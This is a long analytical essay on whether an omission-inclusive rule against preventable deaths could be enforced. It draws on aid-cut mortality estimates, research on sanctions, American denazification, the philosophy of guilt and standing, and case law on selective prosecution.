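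Estimates from other models vary widely, partly because the models cover different things. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, a later study, cites an estimate that USAID averted 3.3 million deaths a year and a forecast of 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if aid from all donors to 93 countries shrinks by 11 per cent a year. *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports a higher projection for cuts by all donors. It also lists models covering fewer countries, which estimate that ending USAID would lead to more than 4 million AIDS deaths, over 600,000 tuberculosis deaths and 2.5 million child deaths.

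This disagreement doesn't change whether the American government breaks a rule about preventable deaths, because one death is enough. The government would break the rule even with a ceiling of $10,000 a life, because the formula requires only that some action fell within the ceiling, and keeping only the malaria nets would have been such an action. This is true even though the average for its aid is higher. USAID managed more than $35 billion in 2024, so a forecast of 2.4 million deaths a year implies roughly $14,000 for each death averted, and much of that money had other purposes.

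### Did the United States act or fail to act?

A rule that counts omissions covers the cuts whether they are acts or omissions. Under a rule that forbids only acts, or punishes acts more severely, it matters which they are. On one view the cuts are an omission, like the benefactor's cancelled direct debit, because the United States merely stopped paying to hold off malaria and HIV. This description would fit well if a government had let a five-year program run its full term and then chosen not to renew it.

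Much of what happened in 2025 is harder to describe as an omission. *Financing the transition* reports that the United States cancelled about four in five of some 770 global health awards, stranding about $12.7 billion in commitments. Clinics had hired staff and patients had started treatment because of those awards, and some might have found other funding had they known. Cancelling a promise can leave someone who relied on it worse off than if it had never been made. An order to keep medicine in a warehouse after it had been paid for would be even closer to an act, since patients would have received the medicine if officials had done nothing.

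The single label "the aid cuts" therefore groups together at least three kinds of conduct. A drafter can cover the broken commitments with a rule about acts and reliance, without holding every government responsible for every program it never funded. Some of the projected deaths would fall outside that rule, because the forecast to 2030 includes years for which the United States had not yet promised money.

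### Many non-rescuers for one death

Suppose a girl in northern Nigeria dies of malaria because nobody paid for a medicine program in her district. Any of the 2.2 billion adults who own more than $10,000 could have given $4,500 toward that program. If everyone else had acted as they did, that money would have raised the chance that she or a child like her lived. All 2.2 billion therefore broke the rule over the same shortage, even though a payment from any one of them would have supplied the missing $4,500.

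The number of violators is therefore a poor guide to the number of lives at stake. Each of the 2.2 billion could have paid for one rescue, but only about 3.8 million child deaths a year are preventable, even by GiveWell's generous measure. That leaves roughly 580 potential rescuers for every preventable death. If a court charged each violator with one death, it would bring roughly 580 charges for each of those deaths.

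The court also cannot match a violator with a victim. The $4,500 in Guinea would have covered 1,431 people, but nobody could have said afterwards which one it had kept alive. This is a problem for any enforcer that has to name the person harmed, as criminal courts ordinarily do.

The demand looks much smaller when everyone shares the cost. At $4,500 a life, 3.8 million rescues would cost about $17 billion, or $8 for each of the 2.2 billion people. The cost per life would rise as the cheapest rescues ran out, but even if the average were ten times as high, each share would be less than $80. Some philosophers conclude that a person owes only that fair share. The formula doesn't limit what a person owes in this way, because it counts what one actor could still have done given everyone else's failure.

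For the same reason, one actor's withdrawal can cause others to break the rule. When the United States stopped paying for a program, every foundation and wealthy household able to take it over was then failing to perform one more rescue.

### In breach again after each rescue

A millionaire who pays for one rescue complies with the rule for one expected death but breaks it for the next. At $4,500 per rescue, she could pay for 222, and she would still be breaking the rule after the 221st. A household with $10,000 could pay for two and have $1,000 left. It would then comply if *t* is one expected death, but if *t* is a hundredth of a death, it would have another 22 payments to make.

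An enforcer can therefore save many lives without reducing the number of violators. If it forced 10,000 millionaires to pay for one rescue each, about 10,000 people would live, but all the millionaires would still be breaking the rule. Anyone who judged the enforcer by the number of violators would think it had achieved nothing.

If the rule capped what each person owes per year, the enforcer could reduce the number of violators. With a cap of 1 per cent of wealth, a person with $1 million owes at most $10,000 a year. That pays for two rescues but not a third, so after the second rescue the person is not in violation again until the following year.

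### When "nearly everyone" would be false

The claim that nearly everyone breaks the rule is safe for governments at the first two settings, but it is weaker than it sounds for individuals. If *t* is one expected death, at least 2.2 billion of 5.6 billion adults are confirmed to break the rule, and a drafter who says "nearly everyone" is referring to people who are well off by world standards. She needs a low *t* to include most of the rest.

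The claim would also fail if the cheap rescues ran out. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, $1 million buys nets for the worst malaria areas of Nigeria at $5,000 a life, and the next $2 million buys nets for milder areas at $8,000. If those were the only rescues in the world and the rule's ceiling were $6,000 a life, everyone who could pay would be breaking the rule until the first $1 million was given, and no one would be breaking it afterward. A single donor could reduce the number of violators from billions to zero. In reality, cheap rescues are far from running out. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and expects the programs it funded to save about 86,000 lives, compared with millions of preventable deaths.

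Finally, the count depends on the words "should have known". That standard covers almost anyone with an internet connection, because they could have looked up the United Nations figures and GiveWell's prices. A drafter might think it fairer to require actual knowledge. The number of violators would then drop sharply, because most people have never looked up what a rescue costs. An enforcer would have to find the people who had, and the more than 35,000 who gave through GiveWell in 2025 would be among the easiest to identify.

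## Checking whether the enforcer can act at all

Once a drafter knows roughly how many people will break a rule, she can check whether anyone could enforce it. There may be far too many violators to punish, the penalties may themselves cause preventable deaths, or the enforcer may also be letting people die, in which case the people it accuses will question its right to do so. The Allied attempt to purge Germany of Nazism after 1945 shows how some of these problems develop.

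### Capacity and the expected penalty

If an enforcer picks its targets at random, its chance of constraining any given violator in a year is *C*/*V*, where *C* is its yearly capacity and *V* is the number of violators. It would need *V*/*C* years to reach everyone once.

At least 60 million millionaires break the rule that asks for at most 1 per cent of a person's wealth each year. Suppose an agency can handle 60,000 cases a year and fines the violator $100,000 in each. Each millionaire then has one chance in 1,000 of a fine, so her expected penalty is $100 a year. If she owns exactly $1 million, she would have to pay $9,000 for two rescues to comply, so ignoring the rule saves her $8,900 a year on average.

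In general, a fine of *F* makes it cheaper to comply, at a cost of *k*, only if

(*C*/*V*) × *F* > *k*.

If her chance of being fined is one in 1,000, the fine would have to be more than $9 million, nine times what she owns. If the agency keeps the fine at $100,000, it has to handle more than 5.4 million cases a year, ninety times its capacity. Even if it confiscated everything she had, it would need to handle more than 540,000 cases a year.

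People also obey laws out of conscience or fear of disgrace, and some millionaires already give more than the rule asks. The expected penalty depends on how many other people comply. If all but 600,000 of the millionaires complied, each remaining violator would have a one in ten chance of a $100,000 fine. That is an expected penalty of $10,000, which is more than the cost of complying. The same agency with the same fine could therefore maintain compliance if most people already obeyed the rule, but it could not get them to start obeying it. More staff would help. An AI system that could process millions of cases might also help, as might concentrating on a small group at a time.

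The agency can still act when each violator has only a small chance of being fined, as long as it has a permitted way to choose its 60,000 cases. A drafter can see the danger early by calculating *V*/*C*. Here it is 1,000 years, so nearly all the violators would die before the agency reached them.

### Penalties that cost lives

Suppose a coalition of states blocks trade with the government that cut its vaccine budget. The government loses revenue, importers run short of foreign currency, and hospitals run out of medicine. Some patients die who would have lived without the blockade, so by the but-for test the coalition has broken the rule too. Seizing the drug firm's factory could also cause deaths if production stops, and sending in troops would kill people directly. But if the coalition does nothing, measles keeps killing children whom pressure might have saved. If the rule counts each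 death separately, the coalition breaks it either way.

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, tried to measure how many people sanctions kill. They compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, looking at sanctions imposed by the US, EU and UN. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes such as new medical technology, and conditions such as income, schooling and war. Because sanctioned countries may differ from the rest in these respects, the researchers also reweighted the observations to make the comparison group resemble the sanctioned countries.

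They estimated that unilateral sanctions, meaning American or European sanctions on countries not also under UN sanctions, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). That is about 3.6 per cent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, and close to some estimates of the yearly death toll of war. They found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions, but warn that their data can't rule out a large one.

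Brutal or incompetent governments may attract sanctions, and death rates under them might have risen anyway. Rodríguez and colleagues checked the timing and found no detectable divergence in the three years before sanctions began. Afterwards, infant mortality under economic sanctions rose by about 6 per cent in the first three years and by about 10 per cent from the seventh year on. They also used votes in the UN General Assembly, reasoning that the United States and Europe are more likely to sanction countries that vote differently from them, and that these votes should not directly affect health. In this test, unilateral sanctions had a significant effect only on deaths in the first year of life. The total for all ages therefore depends mainly on the reweighted comparison, which cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

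Iran is an awkward case for the estimate. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, notes that Iran has been under some of the world's longest and most extensive sanctions, yet its life expectancy shows no clear break when the sanctions changed. He doesn't conclude that the sanctions did no harm. Research on Iran has found repeated pressure on the supply and price of medicines, and he suggests that households and the health system may have absorbed or delayed the damage. His letter is evidence against a large, immediate effect in Iran, but a single country can differ greatly from an average over many.

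Researchers disagree more sharply about Venezuela. Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs claimed that sanctions had caused more than 40,000 deaths there, but *Revisiting the evidence*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, judged their method unfit to establish causation. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles (2026) have since argued that most of the fall in Venezuela's income came before the economic sanctions. They also claim that sanctions raised welfare by restraining an authoritarian government. *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse* disputes the first argument and adds that it works only if one ignores oil prices. Rodríguez (2026) replies to the second that it would require the economy to have been heading, without sanctions, for the largest collapse ever documented. These papers concern one country, so they neither confirm nor refute the worldwide figure, but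 they show how hard it would be for a court to decide how many deaths a particular set of sanctions had caused.

Sanctions against violent groups can themselves cause deaths. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a systematic review, describes a study in which infant mortality rose after the United States sanctioned guerrilla-controlled mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo, apparently because families lost income from mining. Withholding aid as a punishment carries a similar risk. Stanford University (2025) reports research finding that aid sanctions lasting five years or more can undo 64 per cent of a poor country's progress against maternal deaths and 26 per cent of its progress against deaths of children under five. A donor that punished the vaccine cut by suspending its own health aid could let children die in much the same way as the government it was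 punishing.

Under a rule that adds up lives, whether the coalition may impose sanctions depends on how many deaths they would cause. Suppose 20,000 children under five die each year in the country that cut its vaccine budget, and that the cut accounts for 300 of those deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues' estimate for this age group implies that sanctions would increase deaths by nearly 9 per cent, or about 1,750 a year. That is almost six times the number the coalition could save by getting the budget restored. If the true effect were a tenth as large, sanctions would kill about 175 children a year, and the coalition would save more children than it killed if it succeeded within a year or two. A threat that worked before anyone imposed sanctions would save the 300 and cause almost no deaths, but people will soon stop believing a coalition that never carries out its threats.

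### Enforcers that break the rule themselves

An enforcer with money in its budget could always spend it on another rescue instead. Suppose the agency with 60,000 cases a year spends $4,500 on each. The same $270 million could pay for 60,000 rescues directly, through mosquito nets. If each case makes one millionaire pay for two rescues that would not have happened otherwise, the agency saves 120,000 people, twice as many as the nets would. If only one case in four has that effect, it saves 30,000, half as many as the nets would. A rule that requires every actor to save as many people as it can would then require the agency to close and spend its budget on nets.

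People the agency accuses can also say that it is in no position to accuse them, which philosophers call a question of standing. G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) describes two ways to silence a critic without denying her claim. Her target can reply that she has done the same thing, or that she helped cause the wrong she condemns. The government that cut its vaccine budget could give both replies if a donor that had just cancelled its health aid accused it.

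In *Poverty and Criminal Responsibility* (2009), Victor Tadros made the related argument that a state which keeps people in unjust poverty can lose the standing to hold them responsible in its criminal courts, even if they are responsible for their crimes. Macalester Bell, in *The Standing to Blame* (2013), rejected the idea that a critic's own faults disqualify them from blaming others. Even a hypocrite's blame can mark an action as wrong and push the wrongdoer to change. On her view, the donor may deserve blame for its own cuts, but its complaint about the vaccine budget is no less appropriate.

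If Cohen and Tadros are right, hardly anyone has the standing to enforce a rule that nearly everyone breaks. One could soften this by saying that violators lose standing only against people who have done no worse than they have. The agency would then need a way to judge who has done worse, which it also needs for choosing its targets.

An enforcer needs less standing to prevent a harm than to condemn someone for it. If two drunk men are about to drive home and one takes the other's keys, he protects pedestrians as much as a sober person would by taking them. It would be absurd to give the keys back because the man who took them had also meant to drive. Punishment is harder to classify because a conviction usually both condemns the offender and deters other people. An agency with doubtful standing could collect the money for rescues the way a tax office collects taxes, without condemning anyone.

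An enforcer's own omissions can still make its use of force unjustified, because people generally accept force only when it is necessary. If the coalition could buy the missing vaccines for less than it would lose by blocking trade, it doesn't need to block trade to save the children. It can fairly say that the government ought to pay for its own vaccines, but then it is using force to settle who pays, when it could vaccinate the children in the meantime.

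### Denazification in the American zone of Germany

After the war, the Americans set out to remove Nazis from positions of influence in their occupation zone. They began with a long questionnaire, the Fragebogen, for people who held or wanted public office or a leading post in business. By March 1946 they had received almost 1.4 million back, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources. Officials then judged, without a trial, whether each person was fit for a particular job.

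That month the states of the zone passed the Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism, which moved the work to German tribunals. Every resident over eighteen had to register, and about 13.4 million people eventually did. Prosecutors found 3.67 million of them chargeable, or about 27 per cent. OMGUS's *Denazification (Cumulative Review)* (1948), the American military government's own account, explains that the law covered all members of the Nazi party and its formations, except two youth organizations.

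The law's stated targets were people who had actively supported the regime, violated principles of justice or selfishly exploited the conditions it created. Unlike an omission-inclusive harm rule, the law did not make having stood by a charge in itself. But it still required an enforcer to deal with millions of violators, and its drafters made sure the judges had standing to enforce it by choosing people who had not broken it. McCloy (1950), then the American High Commissioner for Germany, reported in *The Present Status of Denazification* that tribunal members had to be known as active opponents of Nazism. Drafters of an omission-inclusive rule would have great difficulty finding judges with no preventable deaths to answer for.

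The tribunals soon fell behind. From October 1946 to March 1947 they completed about 32,000 trials a month, and OMGUS calculated that at this rate they would need eight and a half years to finish. Regulations required them to try the most serious cases first, but they mostly did the opposite. The law barred everyone chargeable from any job above ordinary labor until a tribunal cleared them, so minor party members pressed for early hearings in order to go back to work, while people who expected severe penalties were happy to wait. By the end of May 1947, the tribunals had tried 38 per cent of the less incriminated and only 18 per cent of the heavily incriminated.

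The ban on skilled work needed no trial, so the authorities could apply it to millions of people at once. But it also punished people whom the tribunals would later clear, and gave them a strong reason to press for their cases to be heard before the more serious ones. An automatic penalty, such as freezing the savings of everyone in breach, would probably put the same pressure on whatever body hears the appeals.

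The authorities eventually reduced the number of violators they had to try. A Youth Amnesty in August 1946 covered people born after the start of 1919. The Christmas Amnesty that December covered people with low incomes and little property, and those who were more than half disabled. Neither applied to people facing the most serious charges. In October 1947, the authorities also let ordinary followers return to most jobs before their hearings and relaxed the requirement to charge people by party rank. In December 1947, the backlog fell by about 177,000 cases, compared with about 50,000 a month before, and more than 107,000 of those cases ended in an amnesty without trial.

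McCloy gave the outcomes up to September 1950:

| Outcome | People | Share of those chargeable |
|---|---|---|
| Amnestied by a prosecutor or tribunal | 2,777,444 | 75.7% |
| Case dropped by a prosecutor for other reasons | 252,875 | 6.9% |
| Follower | 487,996 | 13.3% |
| Lesser offender | 106,995 | 2.9% |
| Offender | 22,598 | 0.6% |
| Major offender | 1,698 | 0.05% |
| Exonerated | 18,571 | 0.5% |
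| Still waiting for a first decision | 1,062 | 0.03% |

Fewer than one chargeable person in 2,000 was finally classified as a major offender. This figure doesn't measure how many of the worst Nazis escaped, because Allied and German courts tried war criminals separately, and some people charged at the higher levels had done little more than hold a rank. But the delay helped serious offenders. At the tribunals' target date of May 1948, about 32,000 cases against heavily incriminated people made up most of what remained. McCloy admitted that by the time many such cases came to trial, Germans were "too tired of the whole business" to care much about the result. He also reported general agreement that it would have been wiser to punish the real activists promptly and treat the rest more leniently.

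McCloy's explanation of why some tribunals let off prominent Nazis is also relevant to failures to help. A rich employer might have given the party a great deal of money but treated the people around him kindly, while a cobbler might have denounced his neighbors to the Gestapo. A tribunal of local people gave the cobbler the heavier penalty, although men like him had depended on donations from men like the employer. Judges who rely on what they have seen themselves will probably also go easy on a household whose savings could have kept a distant clinic open.

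The French zone adopted similar laws without making everyone register, so its tribunals proceeded against only a limited number of people. It is hard to say which zone did better because, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones*, the zones collected their figures differently and did not put the same kinds of people in each of the five categories.

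The American authorities could close a case for good by granting amnesty for past Nazi party membership, because they had dissolved the party and nobody could join it again. Amnesty would not do this for a rule about preventable deaths, because people forgiven for last year's deaths would be in breach again this year.

### Jaspers and Arendt on universal guilt

Nearly three-quarters of the people who registered were not chargeable, and many of them had stood by while their neighbors disappeared. Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher whom the Nazis had forced out of his university post, asked what such people were guilty of in *The Question of German Guilt* (1946). He distinguished criminal guilt, which courts judge; political guilt, which citizens share for what their state has done; and moral guilt, which each person has to settle with his own conscience. He thought only God could judge a fourth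 kind, metaphysical guilt, which a person bears if he fails to do everything he can to prevent crimes that happen in his presence or with his knowledge.

A harm rule that counts omissions lets an enforcer judge something very close to metaphysical guilt. Jaspers would have objected to this even if the enforcer could handle every case, because he thought no human court had the authority. His view doesn't excuse every omission. A nurse who withholds an antidote breaks a specific duty, and a court can punish her for that without asking whether she did everything possible for everybody. He kept the general demand to do all one can away from courts. A reader who does not believe in God can still accept this limit, because no human judge meets that demand either.

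Jaspers's idea of political guilt suggests another way to deal with a failure that nearly everyone shares. He thought citizens could owe reparations for what their state had done, even if they had committed no crime themselves. A government can collect these payments from everyone through taxes, without selecting violators or deciding who was worst.

Hannah Arendt, a former student of Jaspers, put the case against universal guilt more bluntly. In her 1968 lecture *Collective Responsibility*, she said that where all are guilty, nobody is. She was answering Germans who had declared after the war that they were all guilty, which she thought had mostly helped the people who really were. She had made a similar argument in 1945, before Jaspers's book appeared. The two agreed on a good deal, including that citizens can be responsible for what their political community does. But she kept the word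 "guilt" for what a particular person has done, because the word is meant to single someone out.

Taken literally, her remark is false. If everyone in a village takes part in a robbery, they are all guilty, and a court with enough time could convict them all. The remark is more convincing as a warning that people learn less from an accusation once it applies to nearly everybody. By March 1947, the denazification tribunals had classified about half of the people charged as offenders as followers. Some of them were only followers, because prosecutors had been obliged to charge by rank whatever the evidence showed. But anyone who had done worse and persuaded a tribunal otherwise now had the same official label as hundreds of thousands of ordinary party members.

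## Testing whether the choice of targets is arbitrary

When nearly everyone has broken a rule, an official who wants to punish a particular person can usually do so lawfully. Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, warned of this in an April 1940 speech to the country's chief federal prosecutors, reprinted in full in The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026). Jackson said that even ten times his department's staff could not pursue every probable violation of federal law, and that police who enforced the traffic laws strictly would arrest half the drivers on any given morning. Prosecutors therefore have to pick their cases, and he said that in practice they must choose those with the most flagrant offence, the greatest public harm and the most certain proof.

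But a prosecutor who can choose cases can also choose defendants. Jackson thought there were so many crimes on the books that a prosecutor could probably find at least a technical violation by almost anyone. The prosecutor could then pick someone he disliked and search the law books for an offence, rather than start with a crime and look for whoever committed it. The real reason for the prosecution would be that the defendant was unpopular or in the prosecutor's way.

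Under a rule about preventable deaths, a prosecutor who wanted to silence a newspaper owner for criticizing the government would find an offense immediately, because the owner has savings and children died this year. Jackson's three grounds for choosing cases would hardly restrain this prosecutor, because they point to different people. The government may be responsible for the greatest harm, while the proof may be most certain against a donor who has written about what it costs to save a life and so cannot deny that she knew. The prosecutor could therefore charge almost anyone by stressing whichever ground suits him.

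Jackson relied mainly on the prosecutor's character. He said that the qualities of a good prosecutor are impossible to define, and that people who need to be told would not understand anyway. Hagan Scotten, a federal prosecutor in New York for ten years, recently defended this view. He argued that Jackson's speech does more good than departmental rules when lawyers follow it. But The Jackson List claims that the department's present leaders act out of the political and personal animus that Jackson deplored. That is the judgment of an admirer of Jackson, but if it is right, the speech does not protect anyone from those leaders.

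Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, put more trust in written policy. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he argued that officials have much more discretion than they need. He wanted to keep some, since some cases call for individual treatment, but to limit it, structure it through published policies and reasons, and have someone else check how officials use it. An enforcer that followed his advice would publish its priorities and explain each departure from them, and an outsider could then compare the explanations with the priorities.

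### Who gains from a broad law

Stuntz tried to explain why American criminal law became so broad. In his account, legislators win votes by looking tough on crime, and they risk little by passing broad laws because they expect prosecutors to leave sympathetic violators alone. Broad laws also help prosecutors, who can charge whichever offence is easiest to prove and add overlapping charges until a defendant pleads guilty. Stuntz feared that the law was moving toward making everyone a felon.

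The same incentives would favor a broad rule about preventable deaths. A legislator could vote for a rule against letting children die without worrying much that constituents would lose their savings, and a prosecutor would gain a charge that requires no proof of any act. However, Stuntz argues from incentives rather than measurements, and his argument applies less well to a treaty. A government that expects other states to enforce the treaty against it has good reason to ask for narrower wording.

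### Speeding tickets in Florida

To find out whether officials choose fairly among violators, a researcher needs to know about the violators they left alone. Police records usually cover only the people officers stopped. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023) explains how those records can mislead. Suppose officers stop white drivers only at 20 miles an hour over the limit but stop minority drivers at 10 over, and then fine everyone strictly according to speed. The records will show minority drivers paying smaller fines on average, so the police will appear lenient toward minority drivers even though they are treating them more harshly.

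The researchers solved this problem with data from the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose drivers' phones report their location every ten seconds. The study covers 222,838 drivers in Florida from 2017 to 2020. Its final version, *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, by Pradhi Aggarwal and others, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

The researchers calculated each driver's speed from the distance between successive locations. They then matched drivers to state records of speeding citations by licence number and time, and identified the location reading most likely to have led to each ticket. This let them compare ticketed drivers with unticketed drivers who had gone just as fast, allowing for place, time, type of vehicle and other conditions. The analysis used about 19.4 million readings.

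The researchers also needed to know each driver's race. Florida's voter records include it, and 45.7 per cent of the drivers were registered to vote there. They used those drivers to train a model that estimated race for the rest from profile photographs, names and home areas.

At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket, and they paid 23 to 34 per cent more in fines. The higher fines seem to result mostly from the extra tickets.

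Officers might have had a reason for this if minority drivers crashed more often or were more likely to speed again. The researchers found no significant difference in either respect and concluded that animus was the most likely explanation. That conclusion is less certain than the difference in tickets. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is weak evidence that two groups are the same, and Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) notes that the study had only about 1,400 citations. Officers may also have wrongly believed that minority drivers were more dangerous, which would be unfair but isn't quite the same as hostility.

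The study has other limits. Lyft drivers have a financial reason to avoid tickets, and they speed less than other people. The headline figures treat minority drivers as one group, so they don't show whether, for example, Black drivers fare worse than Asian drivers. The outcome is a ticket, so the study doesn't show whether officers stopped more minority drivers or let fewer of them off with a warning. The data concern a single force, the Florida Highway Patrol, according to Dean Knox and Jonathan Mummolo's commentary *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025). Estimates of drivers' race will sometimes be wrong, but random errors of that kind tend to hide a difference between groups rather than create one.

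No driver could have discovered the bias from his own ticket, because a trooper who stops a speeding minority driver has a valid legal reason every time. The pattern appears only when someone also counts the people who drove just as fast and got no ticket.

The researchers suggest speed cameras as a remedy, because officers would no longer choose which drivers to penalize. But someone still has to decide where to put the cameras, and could put most of them in minority neighborhoods.

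### Vagueness and selective prosecution

Under the American vagueness doctrine, courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it gives the police no guidelines for enforcing it. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court called the second ground more important. California had made it a crime for people wandering the streets to refuse an officer "credible and reliable" identification. The statute did not define those words, so each officer decided what was good enough. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson, who brought the case, about fifteen times in two years.

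A well-drafted rule about preventable deaths would probably pass this test. Once the drafter has fixed the cost ceiling and the smallest effect that counts, anyone with the right figures can work out who has broken the rule. But precision does not limit the enforcer's choice of whom to pursue, just as clear speed limits still let troopers choose which speeding drivers to stop.

The Court came closer to the problem of breadth in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), when it struck down a vagrancy ordinance that covered, among many others, people who were able to work but habitually lived on their wives' earnings. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the ordinance criminalized so much ordinary behavior that the police could arrest almost anyone they disliked.

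Someone charged under a clear law can still argue that the government singled him out. *Frederick Douglass Foundation, Inc. v. District of Columbia* (Rao, 2023), a federal appeals court ruling, sets out what he must prove. He must identify people in a similar position against whom the government did not enforce the law, and show that treating him differently infringed a constitutional right. Two violators are in a similar position if no legitimate consideration, such as the strength of the evidence or the deterrent value of a conviction, would justify treating them differently. Courts presume that prosecutors have acted lawfully, so the standard is hard to meet.

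The classic successful case is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required laundries in wooden buildings to get official permission, and the authorities turned down about 200 Chinese applicants while approving nearly everyone else. The Supreme Court held that even a law fair as written is unconstitutional if officials apply it this way.

Most defendants don't have such a clear comparison. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences asked to see the government's records on how it chose its cases. They pointed out that the defendant was Black in all 24 crack cases the local federal public defender's office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused their request because they had not identified anybody of another race whom federal prosecutors could have charged but didn't. The records they were asking for would have been the best place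 to find such people.

*Wayte v. United States* (1985) is especially relevant because the crime was an omission, failing to register for the draft. Hundreds of thousands of young men had not registered. The government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or were reported by others, and David Wayte had written to officials to say that he refused. The Supreme Court upheld the policy. The government had no easy way to find the others, and the Court saw a strong national interest in enforcing registration. But the policy made an open protester much more likely to face trial than someone who kept quiet. Enforcing a rule about preventable deaths could easily have the same effect if the enforcer began with donors who have written publicly about how many more lives they could save.

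In *Frederick Douglass Foundation*, an appeals court considered a law that thousands of people had openly broken. In the summer of 2020, protesters in Washington covered streets, sidewalks and storefronts with "Black Lives Matter" messages in paint and chalk without permission. This violated the city's defacement ordinance, but police arrested none of them for it, even when officers were watching. On August 1, two anti-abortion organizations held a small rally. Six police cars were waiting for them, and officers arrested two students who had chalked "Black Pre-Born Lives Matter" on the sidewalk in small, faint letters.

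The city replied that the Black Lives Matter protests drew tens of thousands of people, and that arrests for graffiti would have distracted the police from looting and threats to public safety. Rao accepted that this could be a legitimate reason. But the police also made no graffiti arrests at a much smaller Black Lives Matter event on August 16, where that reason would have been much weaker. The city also argued that the organizations had reported themselves by asking for a permit, as Wayte had done with his letters, but the comparison failed because the police did not have to search for the other violators.

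The court let the organizations' free-speech claim go ahead but dismissed their equal protection claim. An equal protection claim requires evidence of a discriminatory motive, which the court found the organizations had not plausibly alleged. The free-speech claim did not need such evidence, because the government may not favor one viewpoint over another even with good intentions. The court had to assume at this stage that the organizations' account was true, so it did not decide whether the city had broken the law.

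These tests would catch only some of the arbitrary choices an enforcer could make about preventable deaths. A household could easily show that millions of similar households had gone unpunished, which is more than the defendants in *Armstrong* could show. But it would also need to connect the choice to race, speech or some other protected ground. If an official chose the files nearest his desk, the household would probably lose, even though no rule or published reason supported the choice.

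An enforcer can also find some difference between almost any two violators, such as a slightly higher profit or a clearer paper trail. If it may decide which differences matter after choosing its targets, it can say that no untargeted firm was in the same position. Requiring it to publish its criteria in advance makes that harder.

### Whether the guilty are wronged when others escape

Even if an enforcer chooses its targets badly, someone it punishes may still deserve the punishment. The legal scholar Ernest van den Haag defended this view for many years in the debate about the death penalty. At the time, the United States had about 20,000 homicides a year. Courts sentenced fewer than 300 of the people responsible to death, and no more than thirty were executed in any recent year. Critics said that such a small group could only have been chosen arbitrarily, and that its members were disproportionately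 poor or Black.

Van den Haag (1986) replied in *The Ultimate Punishment* that "guilt is personal." In his view, all that matters is whether this murderer deserves to die, and the murderer's guilt is no smaller because another got away. He said this would hold even if the state chose which murderers to execute by lottery, or executed guilty Black people and spared guilty white people. He accepted that irrational discrimination would violate the Constitution, but denied that it would make the punishment unjust to the person who suffered it. He thought treating murderers unequally was better than letting them all escape for the sake of equality.

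Van den Haag also argued that the murderer knew about the penalty and could have avoided it by not killing anyone. The murderer therefore volunteered for the risk and cannot complain of injustice when he is punished.

The philosopher Stephen Nathanson had already answered earlier versions of the argument in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (1985), which separated two complaints that van den Haag had treated as one. The first is that courts cannot reliably tell which murderers deserve to die and which deserve a lesser punishment. If so, we can't be confident that the people executed deserve it, and van den Haag's reply fails because it assumes they do. The second is that, even among people who deserve to die, it is unjust to choose whom to execute on the basis of race, money or luck.

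The second complaint depends on whether justice is comparative. Suppose ten students copy an exam and the teacher fails only the one whose parents complained about her. He can admit that he cheated and that cheating deserves a fail, and still object that she failed him because of his parents. Van den Haag can say that the teacher wronged nobody by failing him and should have failed the other nine. But if she never intended to fail them, she used his cheating as an opportunity to punish him for what his parents did.

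*Arbitrariness and the California Death Penalty* (2016) claims that California does not enforce the death penalty arbitrarily in any morally or legally objectionable sense. But Stichter points out that even if murderers deserve death, we still have to decide whether to build institutions to execute them, because those institutions may cause injustices of their own.

### When almost everyone is guilty

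The first part of van den Haag's argument still works under a rule about preventable deaths. If a household really owed its savings to a clinic, it would still owe them even if the household next door, or two billion others, kept their savings too.

His second reason depends on how the drafter wrote the rule. If the rule counts each death separately, a household is in breach whatever it does, so it never volunteered for the risk of a penalty. Van den Haag said that announcing a penalty in advance justifies it only if the threat is warranted, and he gave the threat of an unjust law as an example of an unwarranted one. If the rule has a cap, the household can avoid the penalty by paying up to the cap, and his reason applies again. Even then, people can weigh the risk only if they know how the enforcer chooses. If the enforcer secretly pursues only landlords, a landlord may think his chance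 of a fine is one in 1,000 when it is one in two, and he has not knowingly accepted the higher risk.

The size of the penalty causes more trouble for his argument. The agency that could reach only one millionaire in 1,000 needed a fine of more than $9 million to make paying for two rescues the cheaper choice. If a court decides that $20,000 is a fair punishment for a millionaire who didn't pay, the fine needed to deter her is more than 450 times what she deserves.

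Van den Haag can defend the $20,000 fine, since the millionaire deserves it whether or not others pay. But he can't defend the $9 million fine in the same way, since most of it is imposed because 999 others will escape, not because of what this millionaire did. Van den Haag did not face this difficulty with murder, because he believed that murderers deserved the harshest penalty available.

Near-universal guilt also weakens the assumption that violators deserve a serious penalty. A murderer has fallen far below a standard that most people meet, while a household that kept its savings has behaved like its neighbors and probably like the judge. This suggests that each violator deserves less blame than the number of deaths would imply. The household may still have done something wrong, since a common practice can be wrong, as slavery was in societies that accepted it.

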